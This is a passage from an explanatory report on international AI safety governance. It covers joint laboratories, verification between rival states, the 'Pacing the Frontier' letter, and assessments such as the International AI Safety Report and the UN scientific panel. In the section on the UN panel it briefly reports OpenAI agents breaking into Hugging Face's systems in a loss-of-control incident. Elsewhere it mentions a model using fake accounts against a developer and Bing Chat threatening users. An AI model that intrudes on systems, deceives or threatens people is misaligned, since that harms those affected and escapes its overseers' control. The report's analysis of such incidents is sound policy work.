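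Physicists also broadly agreed on what the collider should look for, whereas AI safety researchers disagree about which experiments matter most, so a single institution could put too much money into the wrong approach. Sastry and colleagues mention the counterargument that separate groups trying different approaches in parallel may innovate faster and then share some of what they learn. The Brussels think tank proposed funding several approaches inside one laboratory, which helps only if the laboratory's leaders tolerate disagreement.

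Physicists can study particles without a company's permission, but the most capable AI models are trade secrets with military uses. The companies that own them also have much bigger computers than any public laboratory. Petropoulos and colleagues mention that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, about twice the three-year budget they propose. The comparison with particle physics therefore supports pooling money for expensive safety experiments much better than it supports creating a public rival to the frontier companies.

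### Objections and replies

A new laboratory would need experienced safety researchers, and most of them already have jobs. If it hired 300 people, including 200 from existing safety teams, the field would gain only 100. Ho and colleagues add that safety research may work best close to where companies develop models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) raise the risk that companies might do less safety research themselves if a public body took it on. Both papers suggest letting company researchers hold a second post at the laboratory. This would keep them near the models, but some of the laboratory's staff would then have an interest in its findings. These researchers could reasonably work on new methods, but should not judge their employer's products.

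International projects can be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that the EU, the United States, China, Russia and others are building in France, is nine years behind schedule. Attendees at the RAISE launch complained that most of its money might not reach projects until 2028 or 2029. Frontier AI changes too fast for such delays. The blueprint's programme directors could make decisions faster, as ARIA's have in Britain, but ARIA answers to only one government. Sentinel's approach, in which one country starts work and others join, seems more practical. Its drawback is that countries that join later will have had no say in the design.

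Leaks are a more serious problem. Ho and colleagues point out that people with access to an advanced model might copy its weights or learn enough to reproduce it. They suggest restricting membership, dividing information inside the laboratory, and giving researchers only the access their work needs. Researchers who need a model's weights, for example, may not need those of the newest model. These precautions would work for much of the research. But restricting membership conflicts with the aim of including more countries, and Max Reddel of the think tank behind the European plan told Swissinfo that a bigger group would be more successful.

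Safety research can also make models more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer and makes it both safer and more useful. A safety laboratory can reduce this problem by choosing its projects carefully and keeping some results private, but a laboratory that builds frontier models cannot avoid it, because improving capabilities is part of its job. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI might calm a race between states, since falling behind would matter less. However, the leading companies and countries might just as easily speed up to stay ahead of the coalition.

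Building its own models would at least make a laboratory less dependent on companies. No frontier AI developer has its headquarters in the EU, The Record reports, and when the US government restricted Anthropic's best models in June 2026, EU customers lost access along with other foreigners. The EU now plans for the possibility that a company or foreign government will cut off a model. Its research programme still invites companies to contribute models and computing power. Google DeepMind, Mistral and Nvidia are among the first to pledge, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

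A safety laboratory could avoid this dependence in much of its work by using open-weight models, which were only months behind the best closed models in AISI's tests. For the newest models, it would still need agreements with companies, ideally also signed by the companies' home governments. Spending €30 billion or more on a new frontier developer seems a very expensive way to avoid negotiating those agreements, although a government that also wanted the economic benefits might think it worthwhile.

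### What rival states could share

Most of the proposals assume that members trust each other. The United States and China have the most advanced AI but do not trust each other, so it matters what they could safely do together.

Cold War governments managed some cooperation of this kind. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. In 1988 scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to try out ways of checking compliance with a treaty, which they could do without a joint weapons laboratory.

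*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of such cooperation. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival the chance to do deliberate harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. The paper assesses four areas of research for these dangers and concludes that verification and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

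Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. This reveals less than an open-ended investigation would. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, similarly restricted what they could learn by limiting the resolution of the cameras. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a rival that helps to design the checking tools could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

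Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a list of what a company should report. Governments mostly write down what they all already know, so they reveal little to each other. Scientists from several countries have found some common ground on protocols. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels that suggest a model may be close to crossing an agreed red line. The danger is political, because governments and companies often try to write standards that favour themselves.

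Evaluations are harder to share because a good test can also show how to make a model more capable. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers have since built this into their products. Tests for biological or cyber weapons can also reveal what a government knows about those weapons. Rivals could more safely share tests for bias or false information, and agree on standards for running and reporting tests while keeping the dangerous questions secret.

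Infrastructure ranges from software to supercomputers. Free testing software such as AISI's Inspect poses little risk. A shared supercomputer poses more, because a member could use it to develop something harmful, though the other members would be more likely to notice than if it used a private machine.

Bucknall and colleagues base their analysis on argument rather than measurement, and do not try to estimate how much good each kind of cooperation would do. Rivals could easily choose only harmless subjects and learn nothing important. Verification is the best candidate because it is fairly low-risk and has a clear use. Neither side can rely on an agreement to limit AI development unless it can check that the other is keeping it.

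### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies called on the US government, in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that could control the speed of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

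The signatories worried that AI systems would soon do most of the work of designing their successors, faster than people could understand or control. They wanted the world to be able to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

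Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a benefit worth 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3.

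Better monitoring could change the companies' decision. Suppose they agree to slow down, and monitors have a chance *q* of catching a cheat early enough for the other company to start racing too. Both companies then get 1, while a cheat who isn't caught in time wins the race alone and gets 4. Cheating is therefore worth 4 − 3*q* on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so it is better if *q* is more than one-third. But if winning alone were worth 30, monitors would have to catch more than 93% of cheats in time. Monitoring tools therefore need to improve as AI becomes more valuable.

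Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and, later that day, to run AI research. To control the pace of automated research, inspectors would need to tell these uses apart without seeing the company's secrets, and nobody has tools that can do this yet. A modest joint laboratory could work on such tools without frontier models of its own or dangerous test questions, so it is probably the most realistic kind of joint laboratory.

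Countries without frontier developers could host such a laboratory. Astralis Foundation, a private funder, has offered about $10 million in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) for work on what "middle powers" can do, including as independent evaluators and neutral verifiers. The UK wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to broker an agreement on keeping AI under human control. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that the agreement will need the support of the United States and China. Verification tools would need their support too, since the tools would be of little use if the countries with the most to verify refused to allow them.

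## International scientific assessments of AI risk

Most governments will never test a frontier model before its release, let alone run a laboratory. They depend on other people's research, and there is too much of it for officials to read. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) draws on 1,451 references in 220 pages. A scientific assessment like this brings together existing studies and evaluates their quality. It should also show policymakers how sure experts are and where they disagree, which a single study can rarely do.

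### What an assessment adds

The invented trial from earlier, in which 4 of 100 novices succeeded without a model and 10 of 100 with one, was too small to show whether the model had helped. Suppose three teams each ran this trial and got the same result. Each trial alone would be inconclusive, but an assessor who combined them would have 300 people in each group and a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 percentage points for the difference in success rates, which is good evidence that the model helps.

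Averaging trial results works only if the assessor has all the trials. If two more teams of the same size had found no difference and never published, the true average would be 3.6 points instead of 6. AI companies run many tests that outsiders never see, so they could distort an assessment without publishing anything false.

Assessors can seldom combine AI studies neatly, because researchers test different models in different ways. Even when the British and American institutes gave the same model the same reading test, the scores they recorded were nine points apart. AI assessments therefore rest mostly on experts' judgement, so it matters a lot who the experts are and how they express their doubts.

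### Producing the International AI Safety Report

After the Bletchley summit, the UK government commissioned the Report and asked Bengio to chair it. The secretariat is based in AISI, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026), with further staff at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded.

For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The 29 include China, India, Brazil and Rwanda but not the United States, even though it took part in the first edition and its companies build most frontier models.

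More than 30 writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists review the early drafts. The advisory panel, senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, and reviewers from companies and civil society then comment on a combined draft. More than 100 experts contribute in all. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. Governments' nominees give "technical feedback only", so no government can veto a finding.

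The Report makes no policy recommendations. According to Digital Watch's discussion summary *AI Safety at the Global Level*, Nelson said the aim was to provide a "ground truth" and leave policy choices to others. This probably helps keep countries with very different policies involved.

Reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies can correct mistakes about things only they know, but they also have a reason to press for softer wording. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. Doing the same for the AI report would let readers see what the companies had asked for.

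An interim report by 75 experts came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, already slightly out of date because OpenAI had announced much better results from its o3 model after the text was finished. Bengio added a note about those results at the front.

The Report's team then began publishing shorter Key Updates because, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025), the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. The first, on capabilities and what they mean for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025). The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Second key update*, 2025).

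The Report's second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, with a narrower focus on risks at the frontier. No Key Update appears to have followed, and no date for a third edition appears to have been announced. That is a long gap in a year when AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Readers needed updates less when the previous two came out, within six weeks of each other and shortly before the second edition.

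### How the Report expresses doubt

On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues wrote that companies' tests "could not rule out" that new models would help novices. This wording describes the limits of the tests, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a claim that the models do help, or for a claim that nobody has shown they do. Five months later, a report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body, was a little more definite. The panel said studies showed AI progressively lowering the expertise needed, but that the actual extent of the risk was poorly understood.

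The Report is vaguer about the future. Bengio and colleagues say AI progress could plausibly slow down by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, which covers almost every possibility. This is honest, but a minister deciding how much to spend on preparing for each outcome also needs to know roughly how likely each one is.

IPCC climate reports use defined terms for probability: "likely" means at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. "Plausible" has no such definition, so one reader might take it to mean 5% and another 50%. If a harm would cost £10 billion, preventing it would be worth up to £500 million to the first reader and £5 billion to the second.

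Numbers can give a false impression of precision when there is little evidence for them. The IPCC therefore uses a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. AI assessors could adopt both scales and write, for example, that an outcome has a probability of 10–40% and that they have low confidence in this range. The 2026 edition moved some way towards this by using scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

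International assessments have to deal with seemingly conflicting evidence about AI's effect on jobs. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree about how large the effect will be. The UN panel cites American data showing a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

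That may be true, but these figures don't establish it. The American figure is for young workers in exposed jobs, and the panel does not say that the Danish one is. The two studies might have produced different results even in the same country. An assessment should explain which of these possibilities it has ruled out, especially when its findings might lead governments to copy Danish labour policy.

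### Grading evidence in medicine

Medicine has a standard system for judging such evidence, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Organisations including the World Health Organization use it to rate the certainty of the evidence on each question as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens, normally starts at low.

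Assessors then lower the rating for any of five problems:

- flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- results that disagree with each other
- evidence about different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question
- too few data for a precise answer
- signs that some results are missing

Reviewers using GRADE can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large or grows with the dose. GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of any recommendation, so a doctor can see whether either is weak.

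The invented trial would start with a high rating because it is randomised. It would lose one level for imprecision and probably another for testing student volunteers rather than terrorists, which would leave it at low. Combining three such trials would restore the level lost for imprecision, but not the one lost for testing students.

GRADE would also expose weak claims that look well supported. The UN panel writes that AI tools have improved learning when they were "human-centred and pedagogically driven" and teachers were well prepared. Its only reference is a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave computers to schoolchildren. The laptops did not raise the children's maths or language scores. An assessor using GRADE would have had to record that the evidence was about laptops rather than AI, and would probably have dropped the claim.

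Critics have pointed out that AI policy has no equivalent system. In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* that policymakers first need to define what counts as credible evidence, because norms differ between policy areas. An AI assessment can cite a large experiment, a company's blog post and a theoretical argument in the same paragraph, and readers have to work out how much weight to give each.

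Simply adopting GRADE would not solve this, though. Its users mostly want to know how well a treatment works on average, while AI researchers often need to know whether something can happen at all. GRADE would give a single case a very low rating, but one well-documented case was enough to prove that Mythos 5 could use fake accounts against a real developer. GRADE would also often downgrade evidence about current models by a level because the studies tested older ones, so most findings might end up with the same low rating.

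A better scale for AI would probably rate the evidence on whether a harm can happen separately from the evidence on how often or how badly it does. The evidence that AI agents can break into other organisations' systems would then rate high, and the evidence on how often they do so would rate very low. This would be more useful to a minister than a single rating in between.

### The UN's scientific panel

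In September 2024, UN advisers asked for a group of AI experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its mandate is to publish an annual report assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without telling governments what to do. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

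The panel has 40 members, whom the UN selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. No country has more than two members. The General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them for three years from February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against. Newsday reports that the US representative called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Two Americans are still on the panel, because members serve as individuals and not on behalf of their governments.

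Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. Its members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund helped pay for the work.

The preliminary report is much broader than the *International AI Safety Report*, covering health, education, agriculture, languages, human rights and children as well as catastrophic risks. The panel found, for example, that machine translation into Tigrinya had translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and antibiotics as insecticides. It also listed questions that researchers cannot yet answer with confidence, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and whether existing methods of governing AI are effective.

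This breadth suits the panel's main audience. Mila reports that the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, not just those of the few countries where companies develop AI. The panel cites UN figures that 118 countries are not part of the major discussions on AI governance. Many of these countries are more likely to use imported AI in clinics than to regulate a frontier developer.

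Because the panel worked quickly, its bibliography lists several works twice, including the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The panel relies on that report for several important points, including its account of the evidence dilemma. Bengio leads both assessments, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 report. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two assessments as independent confirmation.

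The panel's first brief, in September, was about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face's systems. The United Nations announced its findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about whether one would happen was not evidence that AI would stay controllable.

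The panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues' narrower definition also requires that there is no clear way to regain control. OpenAI's agents could meet the first definition but not the second, because people did stop them. Journalists could easily report this difference in definitions as a contradiction between the two bodies. Bengio leads both, so agreeing on one definition should not be hard.

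### Research priorities and legal alerts

The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting of scientists in Singapore in April 2025, sets out priorities for AI safety research. It divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also aims to identify work that would benefit rival companies and countries alike. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the priorities after a second meeting in May, partly because companies are using more autonomous agents. Its organisers want it to encourage governments and companies to invest in safety research.

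A list like this can help funders notice a neglected subject. But the participants are mostly researchers, who tend to think their own subjects deserve funding, and a consensus document can include all of those subjects. The list would be more useful to funders if it also identified which subjects could wait.

The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act has more direct power. The European Commission can appoint up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. They advise the AI Office on how to test general-purpose models and which ones pose systemic risks. If they suspect a model poses a specific risk across the EU, they can send the Office a "qualified alert". The Commission can then evaluate the model, or decide that it has systemic risk even if it was trained with less compute than the Act's usual threshold.

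| Body | Main question | Who chooses the experts | Governments' control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | What do we know about risks at the AI frontier? | UK chose the chair; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | Nominees comment but have no veto |
| UN scientific panel | What do we know about AI's benefits and harms outside the military? | UN Secretary-General recommends; General Assembly appoints | None |
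| Singapore Consensus | Which safety research should come first? | The meeting's organisers | None |
| EU scientific panel | Which models pose systemic risks in the EU? | European Commission | None, but the Commission decides how to respond |
| Climate panel (IPCC) | What do we know about climate change? | Its elected scientific leaders, mostly from governments' nominations | Governments approve the summary line by line |

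The first two bodies overlap the most. The Report's team narrowed its scope partly to leave wider social effects to the UN panel, but the panel then chose loss of control as the subject of its first brief. Some duplication is useful if the groups are independent, since one may catch the other's mistakes. These two share a leader and some of their sources, so they would probably do better to divide the subjects. The UN panel's planned briefs on the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work would fill gaps.

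### The comparison with the climate panel

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 of them are now members. Scientists write its full reports, but government delegates must agree on every line of the summary for policymakers, with the scientists present to keep it accurate. A government that has approved a finding cannot easily reject it in later negotiations. None of the AI assessments has this authority. The UN panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", so any government that dislikes them can say it never agreed to them.

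Government approval takes time, however, and lets governments remove things they dislike. When they approved an IPCC summary in 2014, they cut figures that compared emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries. Scientists began writing the physical science part of the IPCC's latest assessment in 2018, and governments approved it in August 2021. The summary of the whole assessment came out in 2023.

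Evidence about AI can go out of date before governments approve a report on it. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that rate continued and a report took three years to be approved, the tasks would be between 35 and about 500 times as long by then. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* came out about two months after its cut-off for new research, and at the same rate the tasks would have grown by 20–40% in that time. The report would still have been far behind by the following winter.

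Governments would also struggle to agree on a text. In November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report. The committee voted 79 to 57 on AI governance, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Governments that cannot agree on a resolution are unlikely to agree on every sentence about American and Chinese models, although some of those that objected may still value the panel's science.

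The UN has instead separated the science from the politics, so governments will negotiate their own text but cannot change the scientific panel's. The panel presents its findings at each Global Dialogue, the next of which is in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the Dialogue's co-chairs must also hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before a wider UN review in September.

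This is probably the better arrangement for AI. Governments could still add some authority by approving the parts that change slowly, such as definitions and a confidence scale. The experts could then update their findings every few months without government approval.

### Criticisms and replies

The choice of experts attracts some of the most serious criticism. Bengio has chaired every edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and campaigns for action on AI risk. Two days after the UN panel published its brief on Hugging Face, he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the Council faced an "unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had no convincing technical solutions. He may well be right, but a government that already distrusts the assessments can now say that their chair had decided the answer in advance.

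The writing team is more varied than this criticism suggests. Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, who argue for measuring marginal risk instead of focusing on speculative dangers, helped write the 2026 edition. Another prominent sceptic, Arvind Narayanan, was a senior adviser. Even so, appointing a new chair every few years would have little downside and would make the Report harder to dismiss.

Another concern is that some of the panel's members have worked at senior levels in AI companies, although the United Nations describes them as independent of any government, company or institution. Silvio Savarese has been chief scientist at Salesforce, for example, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business. A panel that excluded everyone with such experience would know less about how companies build AI. It would be enough to publish members' financial interests and keep members from working on sections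 about their own employers.

Both assessments also rely heavily on preprints, which no journal has reviewed, and on documents from AI companies. Waiting for journals would often mean leaving out the current generation of models. Company documents are good evidence of what a company has promised, but weaker evidence that its safeguards work. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* put an asterisk beside works from AI companies and preprints where at least half the authors worked for such companies. This warning is helpful, but it appears only in the reference list.

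Some critics think the assessments give too much attention to severe risks. This criticism is fairer now than it was in 2025, because the 2026 Report focuses on the frontier, and a minister who read only the 2026 edition would learn little about discrimination or privacy. But the UN panel covers both. Officials also need outside help most with rare catastrophes, because they cannot learn about them from complaints or court cases, as they can with everyday harms.

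Critics also complain that there is little proof any government has changed course because of an assessment, and this is much harder to answer. Governments welcome the reports and ministers launch them, but this does not show that the reports changed any decisions. One of the clearer signs of influence comes from California, where an expert group advising the governor cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, and the group's own report helped shape SB 53. However, two of the group's lead writers, Bommasani and Scott Singer, also worked on the 2026 edition, so the ideas may have reached California through people who would have given the same advice without the International Report.

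The influence of any assessment is hard to prove. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, two years before governments agreed on the UN's climate convention, and historians still cannot say exactly what would have happened without it. The secretariats of the AI assessments could at least collect better evidence of their influence. Before the next edition, they could ask officials in a few dozen countries which risks they consider most serious and what they plan to do about them, then ask again six months after publication. These surveys would take little effort compared with the time that more than 100 experts spend on an assessment.

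## How evidence becomes policy while the science is unsettled

A minister who knows how confident experts are about a risk still has to decide how much confidence is enough to act on. Medicines regulators default to caution in such cases, but governments have no such default for frontier AI, so people who accept the same evidence can still disagree about what to do.

### How much evidence a rule needs

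In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He and several members of Congress objected that the bill dealt with risks that nobody had yet observed. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) treat the veto as part of a wider movement for "evidence-based AI policy" and warn that the phrase can become an excuse for doing nothing.

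Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani made a more careful case for evidence in 2024, writing that if governments choose "highly committal policy", the risks behind it should "meet a high evidentiary standard". In 2025 the same 17 and three others asked governments to define credible evidence, and added that policy should also help to produce it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies publish more about their safety practices, collect reports of harm and protect outside researchers. They also suggest acting where the case for action is already good. For example, someone who designs a biological weapon with AI still has to buy materials, so checks by suppliers would help even if AI added nothing to the danger.

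Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that the available evidence is a biased sample, so a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect whatever is hard to study or easy to hide. For example, in February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its causes, so other developers could not learn from it. Researchers can also spot a model's openly hostile statements about a group of people more easily than subtle biases in how it describes that group, so a government that waits for clear measurements will deal with the hostile statements and overlook the subtle biases.

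Companies also carry out or pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues point out that the 2024 article by 17 researchers did not list business affiliations for five of them. The article later gained a note about several authors' unlisted affiliations, but the note does not name the businesses. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not make the article's argument wrong.

After his veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that study, accepts as evidence not only observed harms but also historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. It considers the science of AI too young to require the randomised trials that medicine can often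 insist on. Under an approach it calls "trust but verify", the report recommends public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, independent evaluation and a system for reporting harm, but it takes no position on any particular bill.

This broad definition seems right for risks that have no track record, but it needs a safeguard. A simulation of an AI-assisted pandemic can produce almost any death toll, depending on how many attackers the modeller assumes. Governments should therefore accept modelling as evidence only when the modellers publish their assumptions and show which ones most affect the result.

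In November 2026 Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan emphasised making society more resilient and reforming its institutions. Resilience has a big advantage when the science is unsettled, because a defence that costs £10 million and prevents £12 million of ordinary cybercrime is worth having even if the feared AI attack never comes. But it works much better against misuse than against loss of control, since nobody knows exactly what a hospital or a bank should do to prepare for the latter. Building resilience can also be slow. Defenders have only months before people can download models with the skills of today's closed ones, and many organisations take longer than that to replace old software.

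These positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, and Bommasani co-wrote four of the five texts. The writers all want governments to produce more evidence. They disagree about which rules are "highly committal" enough to need strong evidence first.

### Fifteen rules that would produce evidence

Casper and colleagues divide rules into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a ban. But it is a reason to adopt the labelling rule straight away, because the label supplies some of the missing information.

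They list 15 objectives of this kind:

1. a public institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems
2. a register of frontier systems, including those a company uses only internally
3. a record of what each system is for, how it should behave and basic facts such as its size
4. internal risk assessments, which the company must report
5. risk assessments by independent outsiders, with their access and methods described
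6. a published plan for reducing risks to society
7. regular reports on how people use the system after release and with what effects
8. a general description of the company's security measures
9. an account of its computing power, including who supplies it and where it is
10. a record of any procedures for shutting a system down
11. access to all these documents, in full for the authorities and redacted for the public
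12. a power for courts to compare a company's documents with those of its competitors
13. labels on AI-generated content
14. protection and incentives for whistleblowers
15. prompt reporting of serious incidents

By one count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and partly adopted five more. The UK had adopted only one, by setting up AISI. None of the countries reviewed let courts compare companies' documents. California has since legislated on several of the other measures, including those on incidents and whistleblowers, but the UK still has no mandatory incident reporting for frontier AI.

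Most of the list is paperwork, and the twelfth item is there to make companies take it seriously. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, an American case against the carmaker, as a precedent for companies losing after discussing risks in writing. A company that follows such advice will know less about its own products, and so will everyone else. If every developer has to keep the same records, careful developers are no longer at a disadvantage for keeping them, and a court can see who did less than the rest.

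One objection is that such rules would burden companies. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. They also address the worry that a reporting rule could later lead to a ban, arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that a ban was justified, and that a democracy should not be protected from information about what it is using.

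Those replies are mostly convincing, but they do not address a weakness in the list. A duty to report findings gives a company a reason not to look for them. A developer that never tests whether its model helps novices with pathogens can file a short, truthful report. A reporting rule therefore has to name a minimum set of tests, and choosing those tests means deciding which risks matter. Casper and colleagues call their 15 objectives "fully risk-agnostic", meaning that they favour no particular view of the danger. That is roughly true of a register or whistleblower protection, but labels on AI-generated content are mainly useful against deception.

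### The comparison with tobacco

Casper and colleagues base much of their argument on history. They compare a recent letter from members of Congress about AI with two older texts. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain to justify drastic action. The three passages sound alike, but this proves very little, because a call for more evidence can be dishonest in one case and correct in another. Which it is depends on how much people knew at the time and who held the information.

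Studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that it caused the disease in men. Tobacco companies had further evidence of their own, and used doubt about the public evidence to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run its campaign and later broke with the company. He wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

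As with tobacco, the companies that sell frontier AI hold the evidence about its dangers. They decide which tests to run and which results to publish, and they stand to lose money if the results are bad. But researchers know less about AI's dangers than they did about tobacco's. They could count deaths among millions of smokers whose cigarettes had changed little for decades, whereas no AI catastrophe has happened and the models change every few months. The tobacco industry also denied that its product was dangerous, while OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed a call for tools to control the pace of AI development. However, a company that warns about AI in general can still keep quiet about a problem with its own model.

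The history of tobacco is a good argument for making companies disclose what they know, but it does little to show that severe AI risks are real. Governments in 1965 already had proof that smoking was harmful, and AI regulators do not have comparable proof of severe risks.

The space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, is a closer comparison in one respect, because the disaster had no precedent in the shuttle programme. Casper and colleagues say that nine successful launches had led engineers to neglect safety warnings. That is a fair point about reassuring track records, but it is harsh on the engineers. The night before the launch, some engineers at the company that made the booster rockets argued against it because of the cold, and managers overruled them. The crew might have been saved by a way for those engineers to take their warning to someone above their managers, though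 not by a better standard of proof, which is a strong argument for the fourteenth rule on the list.

These cases are also all warnings that proved right, because those are the ones people remember. In 1976 the US government feared a swine flu pandemic after an outbreak at an army base, and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after reports that the vaccine was causing a rare form of paralysis. Drawing a fair lesson from history would require collecting many early warnings that rested on weak evidence and counting how many were right.

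### What waiting costs

Suppose a new kind of AI system might cause a disaster costing £100 billion, and a rule costing £10 billion would prevent it. There is a 20% chance that the risk is real, and if it is, the disaster will happen sooner or later unless the government adopts the rule. A study will settle whether the risk is real.

A government that acts now pays 10, whatever the study finds. A government that waits pays for the rule only if the risk turns out to be real, which costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. But the disaster may come first. Let *d* be the chance, if the risk is real, that the harm arrives before the results. That adds 0.2 × *d* × 100, or 20*d*:

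cost of waiting = 2 + 20*d*

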